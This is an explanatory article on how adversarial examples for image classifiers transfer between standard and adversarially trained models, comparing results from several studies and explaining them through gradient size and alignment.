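# Weak transfer of adversarial examples between adversarially trained and standard models

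## What does it mean for an attack to transfer between models?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in a picture as an array of numbers and outputs a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried to explain why networks with different designs and different training data often misclassify the same adversarial example.

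An adversarial example transfers when it fools more than one model (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*). The source model is the one the attacker uses to make the example, and the target model is the one that receives it. Many papers call them the "surrogate" and the "victim". Transfer is a security problem because an attacker with no access to a target can train or download another model for the same task, attack that one, and send the result to the target. Transfer is also of scientific interest because an example that fools two models suggests that they have something in common.

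Adversarial examples transfer poorly between standard and robust models, which have much less in common than some other pairs of models. A standard model is trained only on unmodified images, while a robust model is trained on images that an attack alters during training to be as misleading as possible.

### How small is a small change?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. For an original image $x$, a distance measure $\mathcal{D}$ and a small limit $\epsilon$, an image $x'$ is an adversarial example if $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. The paper adds that definitions differ on whether the model must also classify $x$ correctly, which matters a good deal for measuring transfer.

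The distance is nearly always a norm of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$, the list of changes to the individual pixel values. Three norms are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

An L-infinity limit caps the change to each value but lets the attacker change all of them. An L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and an L1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Most papers scale brightness from 0 to 1, so "L-infinity 8/255" allows every value to change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Some papers keep the 0-to-255 scale and write the same limit as 8.

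The norms allow quite different changes. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per picture. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) limits changes to these pictures to 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. Moving every number by 0.03 gives an L2 length of about 1.7 and an L1 length of about 92, far over the other two limits. But an attacker under the L2 limit can change one number by 0.5, about seventeen times the L-infinity limit, and an attacker under the L1 limit can switch twelve numbers from black to full brightness.

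In security generally, a threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In this literature, the term often means only the capabilities, expressed as a set of allowed perturbations defined by a norm and a size. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person, but they treat the common norms as reasonable approximations. Fixing the set of perturbations also makes results checkable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim about attacks on many kinds of AI systems, that a success rate is meaningful only under a defined threat model and that rates from different threat models cannot be compared.

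### How does an attacker find the change?

Training a network means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when the network gives little probability to the correct label $y$ for an image $x$. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives how fast the loss would rise as each pixel value increases.

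The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The attack changes every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the image, a perturbation $\delta$ would raise it by $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ are the entries of the loss gradient. Under an L-infinity limit, this sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ equals $\epsilon$ with the sign of $g_i$, which gives an increase of $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This increase grows with the number of pixels, which is why thousands of changes too small to see can together cause a wrong answer. The attack is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error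 rate from 1.6% to 99%. Under an L2 limit, the best single step is the gradient scaled to length $\epsilon$.

Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original picture goes stale as the picture moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

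The projection $\Pi$ returns the picture to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. For L-infinity, it clips the change to each pixel value to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. For L2, it shrinks any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$. For L1, the steepest step changes only one pixel value, so Maini and colleagues update between 5 and 20 at a time to speed up the attack. PGD usually starts from a random point in the allowed set.

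The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255. The network still classified 56.1% of the pictures correctly after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

Those were white-box attacks, which use the target model's own gradients. A transfer attack uses only the source's gradients, and the finished image is then given to the target. Taking more steps on the source does not always help the attack transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that going from one step to ten raised the success rate on the source, a standard ResNet-50 network, from 49.2% to 99.6%. On the target VGG-16, a standard network of another design, the success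 rate fell from 54.6% to 36.5%.

### What does adversarial training do?

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack that looks for the perturbation in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed pictures. In practice, the computer runs PGD on each picture in a batch against the current weights, updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, then runs PGD afresh on the next batch against the updated weights. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the worst-case picture as fixed when updating the weights. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum,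 but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily.

The size of $\mathcal{S}$ is the training radius, which is fixed once the robust model is trained. The attack budget is the perturbation size that a later attacker may use. Papers write $\epsilon$ for both, but the two can differ. For example, a model with a training radius of 8/255 may face attacks of 4/255 or 16/255. If training reduced the objective to zero, no allowed perturbation would work, but robust models fall well short of this, as the 45.8% shows. "Robust model" also implies training with a multi-step attack. Models trained on one-step attacks need separate treatment because their gradients can mislead the attacker (gradient masking).

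Transfer between standard and adversarially trained (robust) models can go in four directions, named with the source first. Standard to standard is the classic case. In standard to robust transfer, the attacker crafts examples on a standard model and uses them against a robust one. Robust to standard is the reverse. In robust to robust transfer, both models have had adversarial training, perhaps with different radii or norms. The two mixed directions need to be measured separately, because the transfer rate for a pair of models can be quite different when the source and target are swapped.

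### How do researchers measure transfer, and what can go wrong?

The basic measure is the transfer success rate. For $N$ adversarial examples made on the source, and a target classifier $f_t$, it is the share that the target misclassifies:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_t(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}) \neq y_i\right]$$

Some papers report the target's accuracy under attack instead, which is one minus this rate, so that a low number means strong transfer.

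The formula counts every mistake, including those that the target would have made anyway. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, 20% of images fool it without any change, as Carlini and Wagner noted. Robust models make more of these mistakes, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Maini and colleagues got 83.3% clean accuracy from training against L-infinity perturbations, 90.2% against L2 and 73.3% against L1. The L1-trained model therefore misclassifies 26.7% of unmodified images, and the formula would count all of these as successful attacks.

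In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, a plain multi-step attack fooled an undefended VGG-16 on 36.5% of the pictures, and a more elaborate one fooled it on 87.8%. Against an adversarially trained model, the same two attacks scored 39.7% and 42.9%. Neither attack probably did much to the adversarially trained model, and most of the 40% or so probably consists of pictures it gets wrong even without an attack. This floor probably explains why the plain attack scored higher on the adversarially trained model than on VGG-16.

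Carlini and colleagues advise reporting clean accuracy next to every attack result, so that readers can subtract the errors a model makes without an attack. Subtraction is only approximate, because a perturbation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. A more precise method is to test only pictures that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack, so that each model starts with an error rate of zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, did this with 100 pictures and five networks, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, did it with 500 pictures. However, the resulting test set favours easy pictures and changes with the list of models, so exact rates from two such papers still can't be compared directly.

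A second correction deals with targets that are simply hard to fool. With a budget of 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues could fool a standard ResNet-50 on every picture by white-box PGD, but four robust models on only 14.2% to 42.0%. A transferred attack can hardly be expected to beat those figures. They therefore divide:

$$\text{normalised transfer} = \frac{\text{transfer success rate}}{\text{white-box success rate on the same target}}$$

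with the same budget above and below the line. An invented example shows how much hangs on both corrections. Suppose that three targets each misclassify 150 of 1,000 transferred examples.

| | Target A (standard) | Target B (robust) | Target C (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the clean pictures | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Transfer success rate | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| White-box success rate | 100% | 30% | 50% |
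| Normalised transfer | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Transfer to A is weak because the model is vulnerable on every picture, but the transferred attack fools it on only about one in seven. The same 15% success rate against B is half of what a direct attack could achieve, so the source and target share many vulnerabilities. Transfer to C is the weakest of the three, though its uncorrected ratio looks middling because the tester forgot to remove the clean errors from both the numerator and the denominator. Removing them leaves 2 points over 37, or about 0.05.

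A weakness of normalised transfer is that it depends on how good the white-box attack was. On one robust ResNet-50, Wang, Zheng and colleagues got 32.2% white-box success with PGD and only 13.4% with a method designed for transfer. A transfer success rate of 7% would normalise to 0.22 using the first figure and 0.52 using the second. A ratio above 1 is a warning sign that the white-box attack is failing because of a problem with the attack itself. For someone who runs the target system, the raw rate still matters most, because it is the share of attacks that get through.

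Some papers also use a different denominator under the same name. The "transfer rate" in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) is computed only over examples that fooled the source. This makes little difference for a standard source, since nearly all examples fool it, but it can make a large difference for a robust one. If PGD fools a robust source on 300 of 1,000 pictures, and 90 of those (and no others) also fool the target, the success rate is 9% over all 1,000 pictures and 30% over the 300 that fooled the source.

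Transfer research commonly uses an L-infinity budget of 16/255, twice the training radius of many robust models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues prefer 4/255. They argue that changes as large as 16/255 can spoil an image enough to lower any model's accuracy, even if the models share no particular weakness. In the extreme case, an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half the brightness range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square.

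All these rates are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack picks a wrong label in advance, lowers the loss for that label, and succeeds only if the target model outputs it. Liu and colleagues call the share of examples that succeed this way the matching rate. If an example is meant to make a dog look like a teapot and the target model labels it a cat, it counts as a success only under the untargeted measure. Targeted success is better evidence of a shared weakness, because a model will seldom give a merely damaged picture one chosen label out of the thousand in ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. But the targeted measure can be too strict to be useful. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that at 4/255 nearly every targeted attack between standard models scored close to zero, which makes it impossible to distinguish strong transfer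 from weak using those scores.

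## How much damage do attacks do in each of the four directions?

Two papers from 2017 measured all four directions on CIFAR-10, and both found that multi-step attacks worked best between networks trained the same way. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) trained two standard 20-layer networks and two adversarially trained ones, then used one of each kind as a source and the other as a target. Both sources started from the same random weights, so the training method was the main difference between them. The attack took 20 steps with a budget of 16/255.

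The standard target classified 2.7% of the adversarial pictures correctly when they were made with the standard source, and 60.1% when they were made with the adversarially trained source. The adversarially trained target classified 55.8% correctly when they were made with the standard source, and 28.5% when they were made with the adversarially trained one. Probably few of these errors would have occurred on unmodified pictures, since a deeper network that Na and colleagues trained by the same adversarial method classified 92.3% of those correctly.

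However, Na and colleagues used single-step training, in which one-step adversarial examples replace some of the pictures in each batch. Networks trained this way resist one-step attacks but are much less resistant to attacks with more steps, so they are not robust models in the sense used here. The pattern also changed when the attack took only one step, with examples from the adversarially trained source doing less damage to both targets. They left the standard target with 31.6% accuracy and the adversarially trained target with 82.7%, compared with 16.2% and 66.7% for examples from the standard source. Na and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had made the gradient at the unmodified picture point towards weaker adversarial examples. An attack that recomputes the gradient at every step can still find stronger ones.

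### How do robust models compare with single-step-trained ones?

Mądry and colleagues trained networks in all three ways, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows the accuracy of their wide networks under seven-step PGD at 8/255. In the transfer columns, the source had the same architecture as the target but different starting weights.

| Target | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Standard source | Single-step-trained source | Robust source |
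|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% |
| Single-step-trained | 90.3% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Robust | 87.3% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% |

The source trained the same way as the target always did the most damage of the three. The single-step-trained network behaved much like the one in the other 2017 paper, keeping 56.5% accuracy against attacks from a standard source. Yet a white-box attack fooled it on every picture, so a target can resist many attacks from standard models without being robust at all.

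Adversarial examples from the standard source did almost no damage to the robust target. They raised its error rate by 1.3 points over the clean error, compared with 37.3 points for a white-box attack, which gives a normalised transfer of about 3.5%. Examples from the robust source raised it by 23.1 points, a normalised transfer of about 62%.

Attacks from the robust network lowered the standard network's accuracy by 15.5 points out of a possible 91.1, or 17%. That is about twelve times the damage from standard to robust in points, and about five times as a share. Between the two standard networks, the share was slightly above 100%, so the seven-step white-box attack was not quite the strongest possible. Narrower versions of the networks gave similar shares: 4% from standard to robust, 67% from robust to robust, 23% from robust to standard and 94% from standard to standard.

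Attacks from the robust source did more damage to the robust target than to the standard one. Mądry and colleagues noted that PGD training improved resistance to attacks transferred from every kind of source except other PGD-trained networks.

The 62% is probably near the top of the range for robust pairs, because the source was an independently trained copy of the target. Mądry and colleagues chose such pairs because they expected attacks to transfer most strongly between them. When the source was the narrower robust network, the wide robust target kept 72.1% accuracy and the share fell to 41%.

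The choice of attack mattered even more. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD for 30 steps with a loss function from Carlini and Wagner. As a white-box attack, it was slightly stronger than seven-step PGD, leaving the robust target with 46.8% accuracy. But when they made the examples on the robust copy, the target kept 78.7% accuracy, so the attack did only 21% of its white-box damage. Estimates of how much two robust models share can therefore vary widely with the attack, even for the same pair of networks.

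### Why does RobustBench rank the directions differently?

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tested a larger and more varied set of models in *RobustBench*, a benchmark with a public collection of robust models. The collection then had 39 CIFAR-10 models for the L-infinity threat model and 17 for L2, and they added several standard networks with 93% to 95% clean accuracy. They made adversarial examples on each network and tested them on all the others, using one-step and ten-step attacks with budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2.

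They found the weakest transfer from robust to standard networks, with both attacks and under both threat models. Against robust targets, standard sources did only slightly worse than robust ones. Both results fit poorly with those of Mądry and colleagues, who found by far the least damage from standard to robust networks, with standard sources doing 22 points worse than robust ones against robust targets.

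The choice of models probably explains the smaller gap between sources. The networks in RobustBench came from many papers and varied in architecture, training method and sometimes training data, so a typical robust source had less in common with its target than a copy would. The networks of Mądry and colleagues show the same tendency on a small scale, since switching from wide to narrow sources cut the gap from 22 points to 14.

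The ranking of the two mixed directions may have more to do with how Croce and colleagues calculated damage than with how well the attacks transfer. They measured the target's accuracy on the adversarial examples without accounting for the pictures it already misclassified without an attack. Most robust networks on their CIFAR-10 leaderboard misclassified between 8% and 20% of unmodified pictures, while the standard networks they added misclassified 5% to 7%. These extra errors make attacks on robust targets look stronger than they are.

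This may not be the whole explanation. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the total error was 14.0% for attacks transferred from a standard model to a robust one and 20.3% for attacks transferred from robust to standard. Counting clean errors makes this difference look smaller but does not reverse it.

### What happens across many models and attacks?

The largest comparison so far gives errors both with and without the clean baseline. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models. They used 18 of the models as sources and the rest as targets:

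- For CIFAR-10, there were 12 standard and 66 robust targets. The budget was 8/255, and the test used all 10,000 test pictures.
- For ImageNet, there were 68 standard and 17 robust targets. The budget was 4/255, and the test used 5,000 pictures.

The robust models came from RobustBench, where most models were trained with multi-step adversarial training. Fenaux and colleagues ranked them by accuracy under a white-box attack and used the worst, median and best model for each dataset as sources.

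With the median robust source, the nine attacks raised error on CIFAR-10 by an average of 71.4 points when transferred from one standard model to another, 20.9 from robust to standard, 2.5 from standard to robust and 9.0 from robust to robust. On ImageNet, the averages were 33.2, 8.2, 1.7 and 4.2 points, in the same order. Smaller increases are expected on ImageNet because the budget was half as large.

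The results therefore agree with Mądry and colleagues that attacks do the least damage from standard to robust. One of the nine attacks was AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses to rank models. On ImageNet, AutoAttack added 4.5 percentage points of error from robust to standard (with the median robust source) and only 0.9 from standard to robust. Total error was still lower from robust to standard (28.7%, compared with 29.3%), because standard models had less error before the attack (24.2%, compared with 28.3%).

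On CIFAR-10, total error was 16.6% and 13.9%, ranking the directions in the same order as added error. I therefore put limited weight on the claim that robust-to-standard transfer is the weakest, though clean errors may not explain all of the difference.

The averages also combine strong attacks with weak ones such as SSAH, which added only 3.3 points of error even between standard CIFAR-10 models. An attacker would pick the strongest attack, and against robust targets the choice of source then matters more than it does on average. The best attack from a standard source on robust CIFAR-10 models was OPS, which transforms the picture while computing gradients. It added 4.6 points, while VNI-FGSM, a gradient attack, added 17.2 from the median robust source. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 3.7 and 8.1. Two of the weakest attacks, SSAH and BIA, did slightly better from a standard source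 on ImageNet.

The average damage from robust to standard models depends heavily on one attack, LGV, which retrains the source model before attacking it. Without LGV, that average falls from 20.9 points to 12.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 8.2 to 5.3 on ImageNet. The robust-to-robust averages hardly change, at 9.3 and 4.4, so the gap between these two directions becomes quite small. The standard-to-robust average is still by far the lowest.

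Robust targets also have less accuracy to lose. Most entries on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 leaderboard lost roughly 25 to 45 points to white-box AutoAttack, while the standard network lost all of its 94.8%. As a rough share of these white-box losses, the damage is 20% to 36% from robust to robust (9.0 points), 6% to 10% from standard to robust (2.5 points), and 22% from robust to standard (20.9 points), or 13% without LGV. By this measure, attacks from robust models probably harm other robust models at least as much as they harm standard ones.

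Fenaux and colleagues also treat the four directions as a game. The attacker chooses a standard or robust source, the defender chooses a standard or robust target, and neither knows the other's choice. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the total errors were:

| | Standard target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard source | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Robust source | 34.8% | 36.4% |

The attacker does best by matching the defender's choice. Against a robust source, the defender would make slightly fewer errors with a standard model, because standard models make fewer errors on clean inputs. But if the defender always used a standard model, the attacker would use a standard source, and the error would be 58.2%. In the equilibrium, the attacker uses a robust source about 95% of the time and the defender uses a robust target about 78% of the time. This mixing lowers the defender's error by only 0.34 points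 compared with openly using a robust model every time. On CIFAR-10, both sides always choose a robust model.

### Does a shared architecture make up for different training?

Fenaux and colleagues averaged over many architectures, so their averages do not isolate the effect of training. Wang and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 with examples made on a robust ResNet-50, and vice versa. They used their usual budget of 4/255 and the same 500 ImageNet-type pictures.

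PGD examples from the standard network fooled the robust one on 0.4% of the pictures, which is two pictures out of 500. In the other direction the success rate was 5.6%, or 28 pictures. Dividing by each target's white-box success rate gives the normalised transfer:

$$\text{standard to robust: } \frac{0.4}{32.2} \approx 0.012 \qquad\qquad \text{robust to standard: } \frac{5.6}{100} = 0.056$$

White-box PGD found adversarial examples against the robust model for 161 of the pictures, while the attack transferred from the standard model succeeded on two, so the low transfer rate is not just a result of the robust model being hard to fool. With so few successes the exact rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 1.4%. The interval for transfer from robust to standard is about 3.7% to 8.0%, so the difference between the two directions is unlikely to be due to chance.

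Wang and colleagues repeated the test with six attacks designed to transfer better. Success rates ranged from 0.6% to 2.2% from standard to robust models, and from 1.4% to 6.4% from robust to standard models. OPS was the most successful attack from standard to robust, as it was for Fenaux and colleagues on both datasets. It scored 2.2% in both directions, so which direction has the higher success rate can depend on the attack even when the architecture is fixed.

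Transfer at this budget is also low between standard models. PGD examples from the standard ResNet-50 fooled standard networks of three other architectures on an average of 2.8% of pictures, less than the 5.6% from robust to standard. That comparison changes the architecture as well as the training, so it does not show that robust models are better sources in general. With OPS, the average between standard architectures rose to 14.3%, far above the 2.2% for the same attack between the standard and robust ResNet-50s.

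### Which results agree?

The table puts the studies side by side. Except where noted, the numbers are percentage points of error that the attack added.

| Study and setting | Standard to standard | Robust to standard | Standard to robust | Robust to robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 16/255 (single-step training; total error) | 97.3 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 71.5 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 (wide networks) | 95.2 | 15.5 | 1.3 | 23.1 |
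| Croce and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 and L2 0.5 (ranking only) | Strong | Weakest | Slightly below robust to robust | Strong |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 (median robust source) | 71.4 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 (median robust source) | 33.2 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet-type pictures, 4/255 (PGD) | 2.8 (different architectures) | 5.6 | 0.4 | 5.8 (different architectures) |

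In every row, standard sources did less damage to robust targets than robust sources did. Standard to robust was also the weakest of the four directions in every row that uses multi-step adversarial training and excludes clean errors. Those rows include tests with copies of one architecture and averages over dozens of models.

Results for standard targets are less uniform. Standard sources usually did much more damage to them than robust sources did, but *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that robust sources did more damage to both standard and robust targets for ImageNet models at 16/255. Results also differ on whether robust sources do more damage to standard targets or to other robust models. The answer depends on how similar the robust models are, which attack is used, and whether damage is measured in percentage points or as a share of what a white-box attack could do.

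## Why do attacks made on standard models rarely fool robust ones?

Attacks made on standard models rarely fool robust ones for two reasons. First, small changes to a picture affect a robust model less, whichever model the attacker used to choose them. Second, the changes that do the most harm to a standard model mostly differ from the ones that affect a robust model. A short calculation separates the two causes and helps explain why transfer is weaker from standard to robust models than from robust to standard.

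### What do the gradients predict?

Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the loss gradients of the source and the target at the unmodified picture. If the target's loss is close to linear, a perturbation $\delta$ raises it by about $\delta \cdot g_t$, the sum of each change times the matching gradient entry. A one-step L-infinity attack on the source sets $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$, so the target's loss changes by

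$$\Delta L_t \approx \epsilon \; g_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)$$

A white-box attack uses the target's own signs and gains $\epsilon \|g_t\|_1$. Dividing the transferred gain by the white-box gain gives the alignment $A$:

$$A = \frac{g_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)}{\|g_t\|_1} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta L_t \approx \epsilon \; \|g_t\|_1 \; A$$

The size of the gradient depends only on the target, and a target with a small gradient resists every small attack, including a white-box one. Alignment, $A$, depends on both models. It is 1 if the signs of their gradients agree everywhere and −1 if they disagree everywhere. If the signs agree on entries that make up 60% of the target's gradient, $A$ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Random signs give a value near zero.

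The L2 version is neater. The attack moves the picture a distance $\epsilon$ along the source's gradient, and the target's loss changes by

$$\Delta L_t \approx \epsilon \; \|g_t\|_2 \; \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Alignment is then simply the cosine.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this account and tested it on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. When two models' gradients were better aligned, the error rate under transferred attacks was closer to the white-box rate. Within each type of classifier, models trained with a stronger penalty on complexity had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. The same findings held for a set of Android malware detectors. None of these models was adversarially trained, so the experiments support the formula in general but do not test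 it on robust models.

Under the linear approximation, a transferred attack with budget $\epsilon$ is as strong as a white-box attack with budget $A\epsilon$. With an alignment of 0.1, a transferred attack at 8/255 is as strong as a white-box attack at 0.8/255. An attack that weak may still fool a standard model on many images, but it will fool a robust model on very few. The cosine is the same whichever model is the source, so for L2 attacks this account attributes any difference between standard-to-robust and robust-to-standard transfer to how easily each target is fooled. For L-infinity attacks, the alignment can also differ between the two directions.

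### How does this work in a small example?

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from trucks using 101 input values, or features. One strong feature averages 1 for cats and −1 for trucks. The other 100 are weak. Each averages 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for trucks, and varies randomly and independently around that average with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature gives the right answer only 58% of the time, but the sum of all 100 gives it about 98% of the time, so the weak features are well worth using.

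A standard model adds up all 101 features and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. An average cat scores 1 + 100 × 0.2 = 21.

Now suppose adversarial training uses a radius of 0.4. The attacker can lower every feature of a cat by 0.4, which leaves the strong feature at 0.6 but takes each weak one from 0.2 to −0.2, the average for a truck. Weight on the weak features now lowers the worst-case score, so training pushes those weights to zero. The robust model uses only the strong feature, and the average cat scores 1.

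| Attack | Size | Standard model's score | Robust model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| Sign attack on the standard model | 0.4 | −19.4 | 0.6 |
| Sign attack on the robust model | 1.2 | 19.8 | −0.2 |
| L2 attack on the standard model | 2.5 | −4.1 | 0.75 |

The sign attack of size 0.4 on the standard model lowers its score by 101 × 0.4 = 40.4, nearly all of it through the weak features. The robust model does not use those features and still outputs "cat". The alignment $A$ is 1, because the attack moves the strong feature by the full 0.4, as much as a white-box attack on the robust model could. The attack fails only because the robust model's gradient is small. At size 1.2, the same attack would fool both models.

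Attacks in the opposite direction, from the robust model to the standard one, transfer weakly because of poor alignment. A sign attack of size 1.2 on the robust model moves the strong feature from 1 to −0.2 but doesn't change the weak features, because the robust model's gradient is zero for them. The standard model loses only 1.2 of its 21 points. It would lose 121.2 points under a white-box attack of the same size, so $A$ is 1/101, or about 0.01.

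An L2 attack made on the standard model is poorly aligned with the robust model's gradient. The cosine between the two models' gradients is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1. The standard model's gradient has 101 equal entries, so the attack spreads its length evenly over them. An attack of length 2.5 moves each feature by about 0.25, which is enough to fool the standard model but lowers the strong feature only to 0.75. A white-box attack could fool the robust model with a length of just over 1.

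### What if the robust model still uses the weak features a little?

A trained network rarely has weights of exactly zero. If the robust model instead has a weight of 0.001 on each weak feature, its score for the average cat barely changes, from 1 to 1.02. But a sign attack on it now moves every weak feature by the full amount, because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. At size 1.2, the standard model's score falls to −100.2. Even at size 0.4, the attack fails on the robust model, which still scores 0.58 and answers correctly, but fools the standard model, whose score falls to −19.4.

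An L2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its gradient entry. An attack of length 1.2 moves the strong feature by almost 1.2 and each weak one by 0.0012. This fools the robust model, whose score falls to −0.18, but not the standard model, whose score is 19.7.

The sign attack worked so well because all the tiny weights had the same signs as the standard model's weights. If half of them were −0.001 instead, the weak features would move in opposite directions and cancel out, leaving the standard model at 19.8. To fool the standard model, the attack needs only 59 of the 100 signs to agree at size 1.2, and 76 at size 0.4. L-infinity transfer from robust models may therefore depend heavily on many gradient entries that hardly matter to the robust model.

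### Do real networks have smaller gradients after adversarial training?

Adversarial training in effect penalises large gradients, because it minimises the worst loss within the training radius. If the loss is close to linear, that worst loss is about $L + \epsilon\|g\|_1$, where $L$ is the ordinary loss and $g$ is its gradient with respect to the input.

Croce and colleagues measured how sensitive the networks in RobustBench were to small changes in an image. For each of 256 images, they searched within 8/255 of the original for the two altered versions whose outputs differed most relative to the distance between the versions. Among networks with the same architecture, the standard one was the most sensitive at every layer. Across a larger set of architectures, less sensitive networks tended to be more accurate under attack.

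Raw sensitivity can be misleading because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes it look ten times as sensitive without changing its answers. Croce and colleagues therefore also rescaled the outputs to a fixed length. Two of the most robust networks had looked unusually sensitive in their middle layers, perhaps because they used a different activation function, but all the robust networks had similar sensitivity after rescaling.

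Mądry and colleagues found an especially clear case in a small robust network for handwritten digits, trained with a radius of 0.3. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer had any effect, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. These filters compared each pixel with a threshold. If a pixel is darker than the threshold by more than the attack's size limit, no allowed change to it can affect the network's answer. Much of an attack made on a standard network may consist of changes to such pixels.

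### Do their gradients also point in different directions?

Small gradients can't be the whole explanation. If they were, an attack made on a standard network would harm a robust one as much as a white-box attack does. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a one-step white-box attack at 8/255 lowered the wide robust network's accuracy by 31.2 points. The same attack made on a standard network of the same design lowered the robust network's accuracy by 1.7 points, about 5% as much.

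The one-step attack uses only the gradient at the unmodified picture, as the formula assumes, so its results are useful here. One step lowered the standard network's accuracy by 14.6 points when the source was robust, and the robust network's accuracy by 20.3 points when the source was another robust network. All three one-step figures are close to those for seven-step PGD, so most of the difference between these directions of transfer is present after the first step.

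Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained networks with a range of L2 training radii on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and measured the angle between their gradients and those of several standard networks. The average cosine of this angle fell as the training radius grew. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training turns the gradient away from the directions that matter for standard models.

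Older studies compared networks trained the same way, and their results seem at first to disagree. Na and colleagues found a higher correlation between the final perturbations that multi-step attacks produced on two single-step-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and suggested that this was why such attacks transferred easily between them. Mądry and colleagues compared gradients on handwritten digits. For the same picture, the gradients of two standard networks with different starting weights were somewhat correlated, but those of two single-step-trained networks were much less so.

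The two papers probably differ because they measured different things. Mądry and colleagues compared gradients at the unmodified picture, where single-step training can make them misleading. The finished perturbation from a multi-step attack may reveal similarities that don't appear in the first gradient. Neither paper provides much evidence about robust models in the strict sense, since these measurements used single-step training.

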